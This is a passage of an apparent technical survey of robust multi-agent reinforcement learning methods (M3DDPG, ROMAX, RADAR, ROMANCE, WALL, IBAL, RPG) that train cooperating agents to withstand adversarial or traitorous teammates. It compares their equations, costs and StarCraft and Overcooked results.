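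These results are evidence of robustness against opponents. In every test, the cooperating agents could still rely on each other. Li and colleagues discuss teammates only in a remark about the choice of $\alpha$, where they write that ideally the shifts would apply only to competitors, but that they found smaller shifts to collaborators' actions could improve the policies further. They give no separate figures for this, and better play in a mixed game does not show that a team can withstand an adversarial teammate.

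### ROMAX and a bound on the worst case

A single gradient step finds one harmful set of actions, but others may be much worse. Sun, Kim and How (2021) point out in *ROMAX* that the value after the step is therefore an upper bound on the true minimum, and that raising this bound in training does not guarantee that the minimum rises. Their method uses a lower bound instead.

The difficulty lies in the units of the critic's network. Each one takes an input $z$ and outputs $x = \max(0, z)$, which gives the network's output its many bends. ROMAX first works out a lower limit $l$ and an upper limit $u$ for each unit's input. It then lets the output be any number that satisfies

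$$x \geq 0, \qquad x \geq z, \qquad x \leq \frac{u(z-l)}{u-l}$$

If the input can range from −1 to 1 and happens to be 0, the real unit outputs 0, while the relaxed one may output anything from 0 to 0.5. All the constraints are now straight lines, so minimising the relaxed critic $\bar{Q}_i$ is a linear program, a kind of problem that computers solve efficiently. The real network is one of the possibilities that the relaxation allows, which means that the relaxed minimum cannot be higher than the real one. If $\mathcal{B}$ is the set of actions under consideration and the gradient step stays within it, then

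$$\min_{a_{-i}\in\mathcal{B}} \bar{Q}_i \;\leq\; \min_{a_{-i}\in\mathcal{B}} Q_i \;\leq\; Q_i(\text{after one gradient step})$$

where $a_{-i}$ stands for the actions of all agents other than $i$. ROMAX trains agent $i$ to maximise a mixture of the ordinary value and the lower bound, $(1-\kappa_i)Q_i + \kappa_i \min \bar{Q}_i$. The weight $\kappa_i$ stays below 1 because the bound can be very loose early in training, which would make learning unstable.

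For a given situation and action by agent $i$, the bound gives a value that the critic's estimate cannot fall below as long as the others' actions stay within $\mathcal{B}$, a small ball around the actions they would normally take. In the experiments, the radius of this ball was at most 0.1. In the first example above, a ball of radius 0.1 around $a = 0.5$ extends down only to 0.4, so the bound does not cover the hostile action at −1, and the worst value within the ball is the same −0.36 that M3DDPG found.

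The bound also does not apply to the actual return, because the critic is a learned estimate and may be wrong. Training can also improve the mixed objective while the bound falls, if the ordinary value rises enough.

Sun and colleagues compared the three methods in predator-prey and physical deception. Each score below is a method's average reward per step, summed over both roles, against policies from all three methods.

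| Task | MADDPG | M3DDPG | ROMAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predator-prey | −2.19 | −1.53 | −0.05 |
| Physical deception | −1.46 | −1.55 | −0.81 |

ROMAX did best in both tasks, and each training iteration took only about 8% longer than MADDPG's. M3DDPG did slightly worse than MADDPG in physical deception, which Sun and colleagues attribute to a step size that suited one task but not the other. They also froze the prey and trained new predators to exploit it, so the attackers were again opponents rather than teammates. ROMAX's prey held up best, and M3DDPG's did about as well as MADDPG's. Li and colleagues had found that M3DDPG had an advantage in their version of this test, but they froze the predators and trained a new prey.

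### Discrete actions and a chosen set of victims

M3DDPG and ROMAX both rely on small changes to an action, so they need continuous actions. When there are only a few possible actions, an algorithm can find the exact minimum by checking every possibility. *Robust Multi-agent Q-learning in Cooperative Games with Adversaries* (Nisioti, Bloembergen and Kaisers, 2021) does this with a table of values for every state and joint action. Its method, RoM-Q, also limits the attack to $K$ of the $N$ agents, and the attacker picks the $K$ that let it do the most harm.

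The method builds on minimax-Q, an older algorithm by Littman for games against a known opponent. Ordinary Q-learning values the next state by the best joint action. RoM-Q uses

$$V(s) = \min_{c}\;\max_{\pi_{-c}}\;\min_{\mathbf{a}_c}\;\sum_{\mathbf{a}_{-c}} \pi_{-c}(\mathbf{a}_{-c}\mid s)\,Q(s, \mathbf{a}_c, \mathbf{a}_{-c})$$

Here $c$ is a set of $K$ captured agents, $\mathbf{a}_c$ their actions, and $\pi_{-c}$ the policy of the remaining defenders. For each possible set of captured agents, the algorithm solves a linear program to find the defenders' best policy against the captured agents' worst actions. It then selects the set with the lowest value, and the defenders adopt the policy for that set. The training target is the reward plus $\gamma V(s')$, so training needs no simulated attacks.

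Each update has to go through all $\binom{N}{K}$ possible sets of victims. For a team of ten, that is 10 sets with one victim and 120 with three. The formula also lets the defenders choose their policy after the attacker has chosen its victims. The defence in each state therefore suits the most damaging set of victims, and may be wrong if the attacker has captured a different set.

Nisioti and colleagues tested RoM-Q on a network of two computers that share work. Each can hold three tasks, and at each step it may carry out a task or pass one to the other, for a small penalty. An overflow carries a penalty of 100. At each step of the test, an attacker could take over one computer with probability $\delta$, and chose the computer and action that would do the most immediate harm. Q-learning kept both computers close to full to avoid the small penalties, and its rewards fell sharply once $\delta$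 exceeded 0.1. RoM-Q carried out tasks more often, which slightly lowered its rewards when there was no attack, but it received the highest rewards against every attacker tested.

The attackers were short-sighted. They sometimes carried out tasks because this brought an immediate penalty, even though it moved the network further from an overflow. An attacker that planned ahead might have done more damage. The test also gives little evidence about how larger teams would coordinate, because a team of two with one traitor has only one defender.

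### Treating every teammate as hostile

If an algorithm could solve M3DDPG's objective exactly, the result would be a strong guarantee. Agent $i$'s return could not fall below the minimax value whatever the others did, however many of them were hostile and however well they worked together. This could matter if a faulty software update reached every other robot at once. With only one traitor $j$, the outcome can only be better:

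$$\min_{a_{-i}} Q_i(\mathbf{x}, a_i, a_{-i}) \;\leq\; \min_{a_j} Q_i(\mathbf{x}, a_i, a_j, \text{others loyal}) \;\leq\; Q_i(\mathbf{x}, a_i, \text{all loyal})$$

However, a policy that maximises the left-hand value may perform poorly in the two more likely cases. For example, suppose three foragers can each collect a small item alone, worth 0.2, or go together to a large item that takes two agents to lift and is worth 1. An agent that expects both others to be hostile will choose a small item, because nobody would help it lift the large one. Each loyal agent reasons this way, so the team earns 0.6 when everyone is loyal and 0.4 when one is a traitor. Going to the large item would have earned 1 in both cases, since two loyal agents are enough to lift it.

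In the foraging tasks where no agent can collect anything alone, an agent's return is zero whatever it does if all the others refuse to help. Every action therefore has the same worst-case return, and the objective gives no basis for choosing between them. The agents' assumptions are also inconsistent. Agent 1 trains as if agents 2 to 5 were hostile, and agent 2 trains as if agents 1, 3, 4 and 5 were, but these assumptions cannot both be true if agents 1 and 2 are loyal.

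The single gradient step makes the objective much less pessimistic in practice, but the result does not resemble a traitor's behavior. Suppose the critic sums the earlier example over four teammates, $Q = -\sum_j (a_j - 1)^2$, and each currently plays 0.5.

| Behaviour of the four teammates | Value |
|---|---|
| All play 0.5 as usual | −1.00 |
| All take M3DDPG's step to 0.4 | −1.44 |
| One plays −1, the others 0.5 | −4.75 |
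| All play −1 | −16.00 |

M3DDPG trains for the second row, in which every teammate is slightly unhelpful. A single teammate that is actually adversarial does far more damage, and the exact minimax objective would train for a case far worse than that. The target repeats the small shift at every future step, so its effects add up over an episode, but the imagined teammates still behave roughly as usual and never abandon the team. Some later researchers have used even smaller shifts. *SAJA* (2025), which uses M3DDPG as a baseline defence, applies one shift of size 0.001 to the joint action of the whole team.

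*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* (2023) describes policies from M3DDPG and ROMAX as potentially "overly pessimistic, or insufficiently robust". The same method can have both problems because it trains against too many attackers and makes each one too weak.

Experiments have given mixed results on how much minimax training harms ordinary cooperation. In *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Policies*, Wang and Wu (2019) found that M3DDPG scored worst of three methods in cooperative navigation, and attributed this to its assumption that all other agents are hostile. But they had also trained M3DDPG on the worst of three wind conditions and MADDPG on the average, which may explain part of the gap. In *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty*, both methods succeeded almost every time on the same task when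 the rewards contained no noise.

Ryu, Shin and Park (2021), in *Cooperative and Competitive Biases for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested the opposite assumption, that teammates act to help the agent. Their method, F2DDPG, takes the same kind of gradient step as M3DDPG, but it shifts allies' actions to raise the agent's estimated value and only enemies' actions to lower it. M3DDPG learned slowly in cooperative navigation, but it beat MADDPG in a task where a speaker guides a listener to a landmark. In a hunt with five predators and three prey, F2DDPG's predators caught the fastest prey in 32.5% of episodes, compared with 14.5% for MADDPG and 14.25% for M3DDPG.

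Training agents to expect help clearly improved their results in that hunt, and training them to expect hostility did no measurable harm. Some of the improvement may have come from varying the actions at all, since shifts in random directions also raised the rate, to 18.75%. However, F2DDPG does not defend against traitors, because its agents train with teammates who are even more helpful than the real ones.

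A more realistic objective must specify which teammates might be hostile. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* describes each possibility as a partition of the team, labeling each loyal agent 0 and each hostile agent 1. In a team of five, a loyal agent's four teammates can be partitioned in 16 ways. M3DDPG's objective covers only the partition in which all four are hostile.

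*Defending Against Unknown Corrupted Agents* lets an attacker corrupt any subset of at most $k$ out of $n$ agents. With $k = 1$, only five of those 16 partitions remain. The paper proves that an equilibrium exists in which the agents' policies account for possible corruption, and gives a proof-of-concept algorithm that converges to it under standard assumptions.

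## Training against populations of learned attackers

M3DDPG computes harmful actions inside a critic, and no agent carries them out. Population methods instead let trained attackers take over some team members during training episodes, so the others experience real attacks and can practise responding. But a team learns to cope only with the attackers it meets. Vinitsky and colleagues had already seen this with single robots, which did badly against adversaries from other training runs. Later methods for teams therefore try to make the attackers both harmful and different from one another.

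### A fixed share of antagonists

*Learning and Testing Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (Phan, Gabor and colleagues, 2020) introduced ARTS, which trains a protagonist policy and an antagonist policy for every team member. The protagonist receives the team's reward, and the antagonist receives the negative of it. Before each episode, ARTS replaces a set share of the members, chosen at random, with their antagonists. In a team of four with a share of 0.5, there are six ways to choose the two antagonists. Training separate attackers for every combination would soon take too much computation, but with one antagonist per member, a team of $N$ needs only $2N$ policies. Only the antagonists can tell who is on which side.

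The test took place in a simulated factory with a 5 × 5 grid of machines joined by conveyor belts. Each agent has to visit the right machines for four tasks and reach the exit within 50 steps. Agents can share a position only at certain hubs, so an antagonist can do harm by standing in the way. Phan and colleagues measured the completion rate, the share of protagonists that finish.

Agents trained without antagonists never exceeded a 50% completion rate when at least three quarters of the test team was hostile. In a factory with eight agents, independent Q-learners trained with 75% antagonists finished more than 60% of the time when at least half the team was hostile. Those trained without antagonists never finished, even during training, so part of the improvement came from learning to do the task at all.

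The robust agents also became overcautious. Antagonists approached protagonists to block them, and because the protagonists could not tell hostile agents from cooperative ones, they learned to avoid every other agent. In the eight-agent factory, they completed fewer tasks alongside unfamiliar cooperative agents than alongside hostile ones. Training a single protagonist against a team of antagonists worked worst. Agents trained this way improved fastest for the first 1,000 episodes, but their performance fell sharply after 3,000.

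### RADAR: a random share and two value functions

ARTS requires the designer to choose the share of antagonists in advance. *Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Value Decomposition* (Phan, Belzner and colleagues, 2021) introduced RADAR, which removes this choice. RADAR divides training into phases of ten episodes and draws a new share between 0 and 1 for each phase. It updates only the protagonists in one phase and only the antagonists in the next.

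The changing team sizes cause a problem for the critic, because most centralised critics need a fixed number of inputs. RADAR solves it with VDN's sum, which can have any number of terms, and it keeps a separate sum for each side:

$$\sum_{i \in \text{pro}} Q_i^{\text{pro}}(h_i, a_i) \approx \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{n_{\text{pro}}}{N}\,G\right], \qquad \sum_{j \in \text{ant}} Q_j^{\text{ant}}(h_j, a_j) \approx -\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{n_{\text{pro}}}{N}\,G\right]$$

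Here $G$ is the protagonists' return and $n_{\text{pro}}$ is the number of protagonists in the episode. A single sum over both sides would be useless, because their returns cancel and the critic could fit the data by predicting zero everywhere. The factor $n_{\text{pro}}/N$ is meant to adjust the return for the number of protagonists.

Phan and colleagues compared RADAR with M3DDPG and three cooperative methods, including a version of QMIX. They tested them in two factories, with 4 and 16 agents, and in two sizes of a grid-based predator-prey game. Each team's worst-case score was its lowest across tests with unfamiliar partners, some cooperative and some antagonistic. RADAR had the best worst-case score in both factories and the larger predator-prey game, and matched the cooperative methods in the smaller one. M3DDPG had the lowest in all four settings. But the test antagonists came from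 versions of RADAR trained with fixed shares of antagonists, so they may have resembled RADAR's training partners more than the other methods' partners.

The best fixed share of antagonists depended on team size. Training with no antagonists beat training with half the team hostile in the four-agent factory, but did worse in the 16-agent factory. RADAR came first or second in both without any tuning.

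With cooperative partners, RADAR scored slightly below the best cooperative methods in three of the four settings and above them in the large factory. Phan and colleagues attribute the loss to the extra effort of learning to handle antagonists. Rounding may also contribute, because RADAR rounds the number of antagonists up. If implemented as described, any share above zero puts at least one antagonist on the team, so the protagonists almost never train with a fully cooperative team.

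### ROMANCE and the attack budget

An antagonist in ARTS or RADAR controls its agent for the whole episode. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Multi-Agent Coordination via Evolutionary Generation of Auxiliary Adversarial Attackers*, studied an attacker that can strike any member but only a limited number of times. They add an attack budget $K$ to the Dec-POMDP. At each step, the attacker sees the full state $s$, the actions $\mathbf{a}$ that the team is about to take and the number $k$ of attacks it has left. It may then replace an action $a_i$ with another action $\hat{a}_i$, subject to

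$$\sum_t \sum_i \mathbb{1}[\hat{a}_{i,t} \neq a_{i,t}] \leq K$$

Each changed action counts as one attack against the budget, so attacking two agents at once uses two. Yuan and colleagues introduced the budget because an unlimited attacker could make the task impossible and leave the team with nothing to learn.

**Choosing a victim.** ROMANCE, their training method, splits the attack into two decisions. A learned policy $v(i \mid s, k)$ picks a victim $i$ or decides to wait. A fixed rule then forces the victim to take the action with the lowest value in its own Q-function:

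$$\hat{a}_i = \arg\min_{a_i} Q_i(h_i, a_i)$$

This makes the attacker's learning problem much smaller. On the StarCraft map 2s3z, each of five units has 11 actions, so there are 161,051 joint actions, but a ROMANCE attacker has only six options, since it either picks one of the five units as its victim or waits. Yuan and colleagues proved that, for a frozen team and this fixed rule, finding the best way to choose victims is a single-agent decision problem. Its state is $(s, k)$ and its reward is the negative of the team's. Even the best attacker under this rule may not be the worst possible one for the team, since forcing a different action might do more harm in the long run.

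**Saving attacks.** Attacks usually pay off at once, so an attacker in training tends to use up its budget in the opening steps. ROMANCE discourages this with a penalty:

$$\max_v \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \Big(-R_t - \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(v(\cdot \mid s_t, k_t)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}\big)\Big)\right]$$

The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. The reference distribution $p_{\text{ref}}$ waits with probability $1-\delta$ and spreads the small remainder $\delta$ evenly over the agents. The best policy under this penalty has the form

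$$v(i \mid s, k) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(i)\, \exp\!\left(\bar{Q}(s, k, i)/\lambda\right)$$

where $\bar{Q}$ is the attacker's own estimate of its future reward. For example, take a team of five and let $\delta = 0.1$. The reference distribution waits with probability 0.9 and attacks each agent with probability 0.02, a ratio of 45 to 1. Attacking a particular agent is then more likely than waiting only if it is better by more than $\lambda \ln 45$, or about $3.8\lambda$. In tests on two maps, this penalty spread the attacks over the episode.

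**Making attackers differ.** ROMANCE trains $n_p$ attackers together and rewards them for choosing different victims in the same situation. It measures their disagreement by the Jensen-Shannon divergence, the average distance between each attacker's choices and the mean $\bar{v}$ of them all:

$$\text{JSD} = \frac{1}{n_p}\sum_{j=1}^{n_p} D_{\text{KL}}\big(v_j(\cdot \mid s, k)\,\|\,\bar{v}(\cdot \mid s, k)\big)$$

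The divergence is zero for identical attackers and $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, for two attackers that always choose different victims. ROMANCE averages it over the situations in which at least one attacker strikes, and a weight $\alpha$ sets its importance relative to doing harm. On the map 3s_vs_3z, teams were less robust when $\alpha$ was 0 or 0.01, while larger values all worked about equally well. The attackers can differ only in whom they attack and when, because they all force the lowest-value action.

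As attackers change, a team may forget how to deal with earlier ones. ROMANCE therefore stores attackers in an archive and gives each a quality score equal to the return it earns by harming the current team. In every round, it draws $n_p$ attackers from the archive, favouring those with high scores, and trains them further. It then compares each new attacker with the most similar one in the archive. If the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two exceeds a threshold, ROMANCE adds the new attacker to the archive. Otherwise, it keeps one of the two at random. When the archive is full, ROMANCE removes the oldest attacker to make room, so the protection against forgetting is limited.

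Like RARL, the full method alternates between training the team and training the attackers, freezing one while the other learns. It trains the team with QMIX, but any standard cooperative method would work, because a team facing frozen attackers is solving an ordinary Dec-POMDP.

### StarCraft results and other budgets

Yuan and colleagues tested ROMANCE on six StarCraft maps against attackers from separate runs of the same evolutionary method. They compared it with plain QMIX, training against random overrides, and versions of RARL and RAP adapted to teams. The figures are percentage win rates.

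| Map | Budget $K$ | Plain QMIX | Random overrides | RARL | RAP | ROMANCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2s3z | 8 | 26.7 | 48.3 | 56.1 | 64.1 | 81.6 |
| 3m | 4 | 20.7 | 66.2 | 86.1 | 84.0 | 89.7 |
| 3s_vs_3z | 8 | 30.9 | 54.4 | 60.9 | 65.1 | 90.5 |
| 8m | 5 | 42.7 | 55.6 | 66.3 | 84.4 | 86.2 |
| MMM | 8 | 37.9 | 53.1 | 41.5 | 74.9 | 84.0 |
| 1c3s5z | 6 | 35.2 | 43.3 | 35.3 | 45.4 | 66.5 |

A handful of overrides made plain QMIX lose most of its battles. ROMANCE did significantly better than RAP on four maps, but on 8m and MMM the difference could have been due to chance. The test attackers were new to every team, but ROMANCE had an advantage because it trains against attackers of the same kind. Its lead was smaller under random overrides, where it won 83% of battles on average and plain QMIX won 75%. Without attacks, ROMANCE and plain QMIX both won about 95%, while RARL won 87%.

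In the replays on MMM, attackers sometimes drew a Marauder, one of the sturdier units, away from the group. The QMIX team kept advancing without it, while the ROMANCE team retreated and waited for it to return. When attackers kept the Medivac from healing, healthy units moved in front of a dying Marine to shield it until it could be healed.

Yuan and colleagues also varied the budget on 2s3z for teams that had trained with $K = 8$.

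| Test budget | Plain QMIX | Random overrides | RARL | RAP | ROMANCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 59.2 | 69.3 | 72.7 | 81.7 | 89.9 |
| 8 | 26.7 | 48.3 | 56.1 | 64.1 | 81.6 |
| 10 | 12.2 | 25.5 | 38.0 | 42.5 | 66.7 |
| 12 | 6.4 | 14.9 | 25.9 | 25.8 | 48.6 |
| 14 | 2.8 | 10.0 | 18.6 | 14.0 | 41.5 |

ROMANCE's win rate fell steadily as the budget grew, with no sudden collapse just above the budget used in training. At 14 overrides it still won twice as often as any other method, but its own win rate had halved. These results provide little evidence about how it would perform against an attacker that controls one unit throughout the battle.

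### Wolfpack: attacking the helpers

A team that trains against attacks on one agent at a time learns to help the victim, for instance by healing or shielding it. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack that exploits this response. It overrides one randomly chosen agent for a single step, then spends the next three steps attacking the teammates most likely to help it. The attacker selects these teammates by estimating whose action values the first attack would change most. A separate model predicts when an attack would do the most damage. The paper's defence, WALL, trains a team against Wolfpack attacks.

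Lee and colleagues tested these teams on the same six maps. They also tested ERNIE, a method that discourages agents from reacting strongly to small changes in what they observe. The win rates below are averages over the six maps.

| Training method | No attack | ROMANCE's type of attacker | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain QMIX | 98.7 | 69.6 | 39.4 |
| Random overrides | 99.3 | 76.9 | 63.5 |
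| RARL | 92.5 | 77.9 | 52.5 |
| RAP | 94.7 | 81.5 | 58.5 |
| ERNIE | 99.1 | 76.0 | 50.5 |
| ROMANCE | 97.0 | 87.5 | 59.1 |
| WALL | 99.4 | 93.6 | 93.4 |

Wolfpack attacks cut ROMANCE's win rate from 97% to 59%, slightly below the win rate of teams trained only on random overrides. WALL still won 93% of its battles under these attacks. It also did better than ROMANCE against ROMANCE's own type of attacker, without getting worse at ordinary play.

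The comparison between the two attacks is somewhat unfair because their budgets count different things. Yuan and colleagues count every changed action, but Lee and colleagues count attack steps, and a Wolfpack attacker can override several helpers in one step. On MMM, each Wolfpack attack hits one agent for one step and then four helpers for three steps, for a total of 13 overrides. Two attacks use eight steps of the budget but can change 26 actions, compared with eight for a ROMANCE attacker. WALL also trained on MMM with 16 attack steps, twice as many as in the test.

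The two smallest maps offer a fairer comparison, because there the Wolfpack attacker targets only one helper and both attackers can change the same number of actions. On 3m, ROMANCE won 86% of battles against its own type of attacker but 35% against Wolfpack, so attacking the helper mattered. On 3s_vs_3z, Wolfpack was the weaker attack, since ROMANCE won 91% of battles against its own type of attacker and 99% against Wolfpack.

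ROMANCE's attackers were also much weaker in this study than in the original one, which is another reason for caution. On 2s3z with a budget of eight, plain QMIX's win rate against them was 27% in Yuan and colleagues' tests but 54% here. Across the six maps, plain QMIX averaged 32% against the original attackers and 39% against Wolfpack. These averages can't establish which attack is stronger, because the budgets differed on some maps and the QMIX teams were not the same. But they do show that a team's apparent robustness depends heavily on how well the experimenters trained its attackers.

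Some of WALL's benefit comes from varying the attacks, since teams became more robust when the first victim was random than when the attacker always chose the most damaging one. On the map 8m, training worked best with three helpers under attack. With four, the attack was so severe that the team learned less.

### Breaking up the team

RADAR, ROMANCE and WALL all use attackers that try to lower the team's reward, or the critic's estimate of it. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, chose a different target. Their method, IBAL, splits the team into two random groups at the start of each episode and tries to stop the groups from influencing each other. It measures influence by mutual information,

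$$I(X; Y \mid Z) = H(X \mid Z) - H(X \mid Y, Z)$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If $X$ is what one group does, $Y$ what the other does and $Z$ the history so far, this is how much easier it becomes to predict one group's actions after learning the other's. It is high when the groups coordinate closely and zero when they act independently.

The attack blanks out the parts of each agent's observations that reveal the most about the other group. It also replaces actions in the smaller group with the available actions that share the least information with the larger group, which usually makes the victims retreat. It replaces actions more often once the team wins at least 80% of the time.

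Attackers that minimise value behaved less consistently. Lee and colleagues found that these attackers often made units move back and forth, and attributed this to QMIX's unreliable value estimates for actions other than the best one. ROMANCE relies on these estimates when it forces an agent to take its lowest-value action. Wolfpack attackers use the team's total value instead, but this makes little difference in QMIX, because lowering one agent's value can never raise the team's.

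The interaction-breaking attack reduced win rates on the six maps to 1–39% for ROMANCE and 0–26% for WALL, while IBAL won 78–92%. But ROMANCE and WALL had trained without blanked-out observations and with far fewer overridden actions. On 2s3z and the two maps with three units, the smaller group has at most one member, and IBAL's settings override that member's action at every step. On these maps, an attacker therefore controls one unit throughout about half of IBAL's training episodes.

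The results were closer against the older attacks. IBAL matched or beat ROMANCE and WALL on every map against ROMANCE's type of attacker, though often by less than two points. WALL remained better against Wolfpack attacks on four of the six maps.

In the most informative test, which had no attacker, Lee and colleagues disabled one randomly chosen unit so that it did nothing for the whole battle.

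| Map | Plain QMIX | ROMANCE | WALL | IBAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3m | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 25.0 |
| 3s_vs_3z | 5.2 | 55.4 | 37.5 | 93.5 |
| 2s3z | 0.0 | 8.3 | 7.3 | 81.7 |
| 8m | 13.3 | 18.8 | 25.4 | 87.0 |
| 1c3s5z | 80.8 | 86.5 | 80.2 | 99.0 |
| MMM | 51.0 | 71.9 | 77.1 | 92.7 |

On 2s3z, ROMANCE and WALL each won more than 80% of their battles against the attacks they trained for, but lost more than 90% with one unit permanently disabled. IBAL won 82% under the same condition, so four units can still win that battle. The researchers chose some of IBAL's settings by testing them with a disabled unit on 2s3z and 8m, so its lead on those two maps may be somewhat inflated. It also led on the other four maps, although the same experiments informed its settings there.

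### Variety, cost and resemblance to a traitor

The four methods differ in where their variety comes from, how much extra training they need and how long an attack lasts. The training times are averages over four StarCraft maps, for 10 million steps on the same type of machine. Plain QMIX took 47 hours to train.

| Method | What varies between attacks | Training cost | Duration of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
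| RADAR | Number and choice of antagonists | A second policy for every agent | Whole episode |
| ROMANCE | Victims and timing | 100 hours | Single steps, up to $K$ overrides |
| WALL | First victim, helpers and timing | 100 hours | Bursts of four steps |
| IBAL | How the team is split, and how often overrides occur | 56 hours | A quarter of the steps or more, up to the whole episode |

Only ROMANCE explicitly rewards its attackers for being different from one another. RADAR and IBAL rely mainly on choosing at random which agents are affected, which takes almost no computation, and WALL combines a random first victim with a calculated choice of helpers. Random choices seem to provide much of the variety a team needs. IBAL has no population of attack policies to train, yet its teams were more robust than ROMANCE's in most of these tests. Its extra training time comes from estimating mutual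 information. ROMANCE trains its attackers by reinforcement learning, and WALL trains the models that plan its attacks, so both take more than twice as long as plain QMIX. Phan and colleagues give no training times for RADAR, but expect its computation to grow in proportion to the size of the team.

RADAR's antagonists come closest to real traitors. Each one keeps its place on the team for the whole episode, acts on its own observations at the same time as its teammates, and can carry out a plan over many steps. However, RADAR often trains with at least half the team hostile, and a team with a single traitor may need a less suspicious response. IBAL's victims resemble deserters, at least on the small maps, but they do not plan. Their blanked-out observations also add a second fault that a traitor would not cause.

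The attackers in ROMANCE and WALL are more like an intruder who sees everything and briefly interferes with one robot after another. The victims are loyal again between attacks, so it makes sense for their teammates to wait for them and protect them. These habits could be dangerous with a real traitor. On MMM, the ROMANCE team learned to hold back until its missing Marauder returned. A traitor could exploit this by walking away, much as the traitor in 4m vs 3m drew two allies after it.

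## Limiting the attacker so that teamwork can be learned

In some tasks, a single hostile member can guarantee failure. Suppose two agents stand at a heavy door that opens only if both push, and the team earns 1 if it opens and 0 if it doesn't. If the defender pushes with probability $p$ and its teammate with probability $q$, the expected reward is $pq$. A teammate that wants the lowest possible reward sets $q = 0$, and then

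$$\min_q \, pq = 0 \;\text{ for every } p, \qquad \frac{\partial(pq)}{\partial p} = q = 0$$

Every defence earns the same reward, so training does not favour pushing over standing still. A defender that trains only with this saboteur may never learn to push, and will then fail with loyal teammates too.

In *ROTATE*, Wang, Nativi and colleagues (2025) saw this pattern in foraging and in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare dishes together. They trained agents with teammates that minimised the reward, then tested the agents with unfamiliar but cooperative partners. Of the methods tested, this one did worst in foraging and in a kitchen where the cooks depend on each other. It did best in a kitchen where each cook has everything needed to work alone.

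Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, call such behaviour self-sabotage, because the adversary ruins a reward it would share in the original game. Several methods limit the attacker so that the defender still has something to learn.

### Adversaries that would suit some partner

Lauffer and colleagues allow only adversaries that would be an ideal teammate for somebody:

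$$\max_{\pi_i} \; O_i(\pi_1, \dots, \pi_m) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \pi_i \in \text{BR}(\pi'_{-i}) \;\text{ for some } \pi'_{-i}$$

$O_i$ is the adversary's objective, such as the negative of the victim's reward. $\text{BR}(\pi'_{-i})$ is the set of best responses to $\pi'_{-i}$, the policies that maximize agent $i$'s reward in the original game when the others play $\pi'_{-i}$. An adversary that meets the condition counts as rational.

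For example, suppose two agents each push one of two doors. The team earns 1 if they push the same door and 0 if they push different ones, but the teammate can also jam both doors, for a reward of −1. An unrestricted adversary always jams them, so the reward is −1 whatever the defender does. A rational adversary has to play a best response to some possible partner, and jamming is never one. If the defender always pushes the left door, this adversary pushes the right one, which is the best response to a partner that pushes right. The defender can learn from this, and does best by choosing a door at random, which earns 0.5 on average whichever door the teammate pushes.

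In the one-door task, the condition rules out a teammate that jams the door but still allows one that does nothing. Refusing to push is a best response to a partner that also refuses, since the reward is 0 whether or not the teammate pushes.

**The manipulator.** Rational Policy Gradient, or RPG, applies the condition by giving the adversary a training partner called a manipulator. The adversary plays a separate copy of the game with the manipulator and tries only to earn as much reward as possible. The manipulator tries to steer what the adversary learns. If $\theta$ and $\theta^M$ are the parameters of the adversary and the manipulator, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are step sizes, one round of training is

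$$\theta' = \theta + \alpha \nabla_\theta\, U(\theta, \theta^M), \qquad \theta^M \leftarrow \theta^M + \beta \nabla_{\theta^M}\, O(\theta', \theta_{\text{victim}})$$

where $U$ is the reward in the copy of the game. The adversary's new parameters $\theta'$ depend on what the manipulator did, so the algorithm can calculate how a change in the manipulator's behaviour would affect the victim after the adversary's next update. This technique is known as opponent shaping. Against a victim that always pushes left, the manipulator starts to push right. The adversary learns to push right as well, because that opens the door in its own game, and then fails to cooperate with the victim. It has no reason to learn to jam the doors.

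The adversary also trains with the victim for a small share of the time, again trying to earn a high reward. Otherwise it might play badly with the victim only because the two had never trained together. This practice should also discourage idleness in the one-door task, since pushing earns a reward whenever the victim pushes.

RPG is not guaranteed to produce rational adversaries. Its gradient estimates are noisy and need large batches of experience. Adding manipulators also made one algorithm about three times slower.

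Lauffer and colleagues tested RPG in small matrix games, a simplified version of the card game Hanabi, Overcooked, and STORM. STORM is a grid world where two agents collect red and green coins and earn 1 if they meet and present the same colour. The table gives average rewards in a version of STORM where the agents can't see each other. Some adversaries try to raise the victim's regret, which is the gap between what the victim earns and the most any policy could have earned with the same partner.

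| Victim's training | Reward in training | Unrestricted attacker | Rational attacker, lowers reward | Rational attacker, raises regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With copies of itself | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Unrestricted adversary | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Rational adversary, lowers reward | 0.65 | 0.00 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Rational adversary, raises regret | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

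The victim learned nothing useful from training with an unrestricted attacker, but training with rational attackers made it much more robust to the regret-raising attack. The other rational attack was a weak test, because it hardly hurt even a victim trained only with copies of itself. No victim earned anything against the unrestricted attacker, which collected no coins. RPG prevents such an attacker from ruining training, but it doesn't prepare a team for a real traitor, which need not be rational.

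RPG is better suited to finding mistakes that could also matter with honest partners. In one small kitchen, a team trained by ordinary self-play scored 240, but a rational adversary cut the score to 4.6. The victim expected the cooks to pass each other clockwise, and the adversary went the other way, so they blocked each other.

Self-sabotage also affects methods that train varied partners by rewarding each agent for doing well with its own teammate and badly with other agents' teammates. According to *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), agents trained this way can learn to recognise a stranger and deliberately ruin the game. The paper's remedy, CoMeDi, makes play with strangers look like play with familiar partners. *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (2025) reports that its method leads to less sabotage than CoMeDi in a simple particle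 task where agents can ruin a game by leaving the arena.
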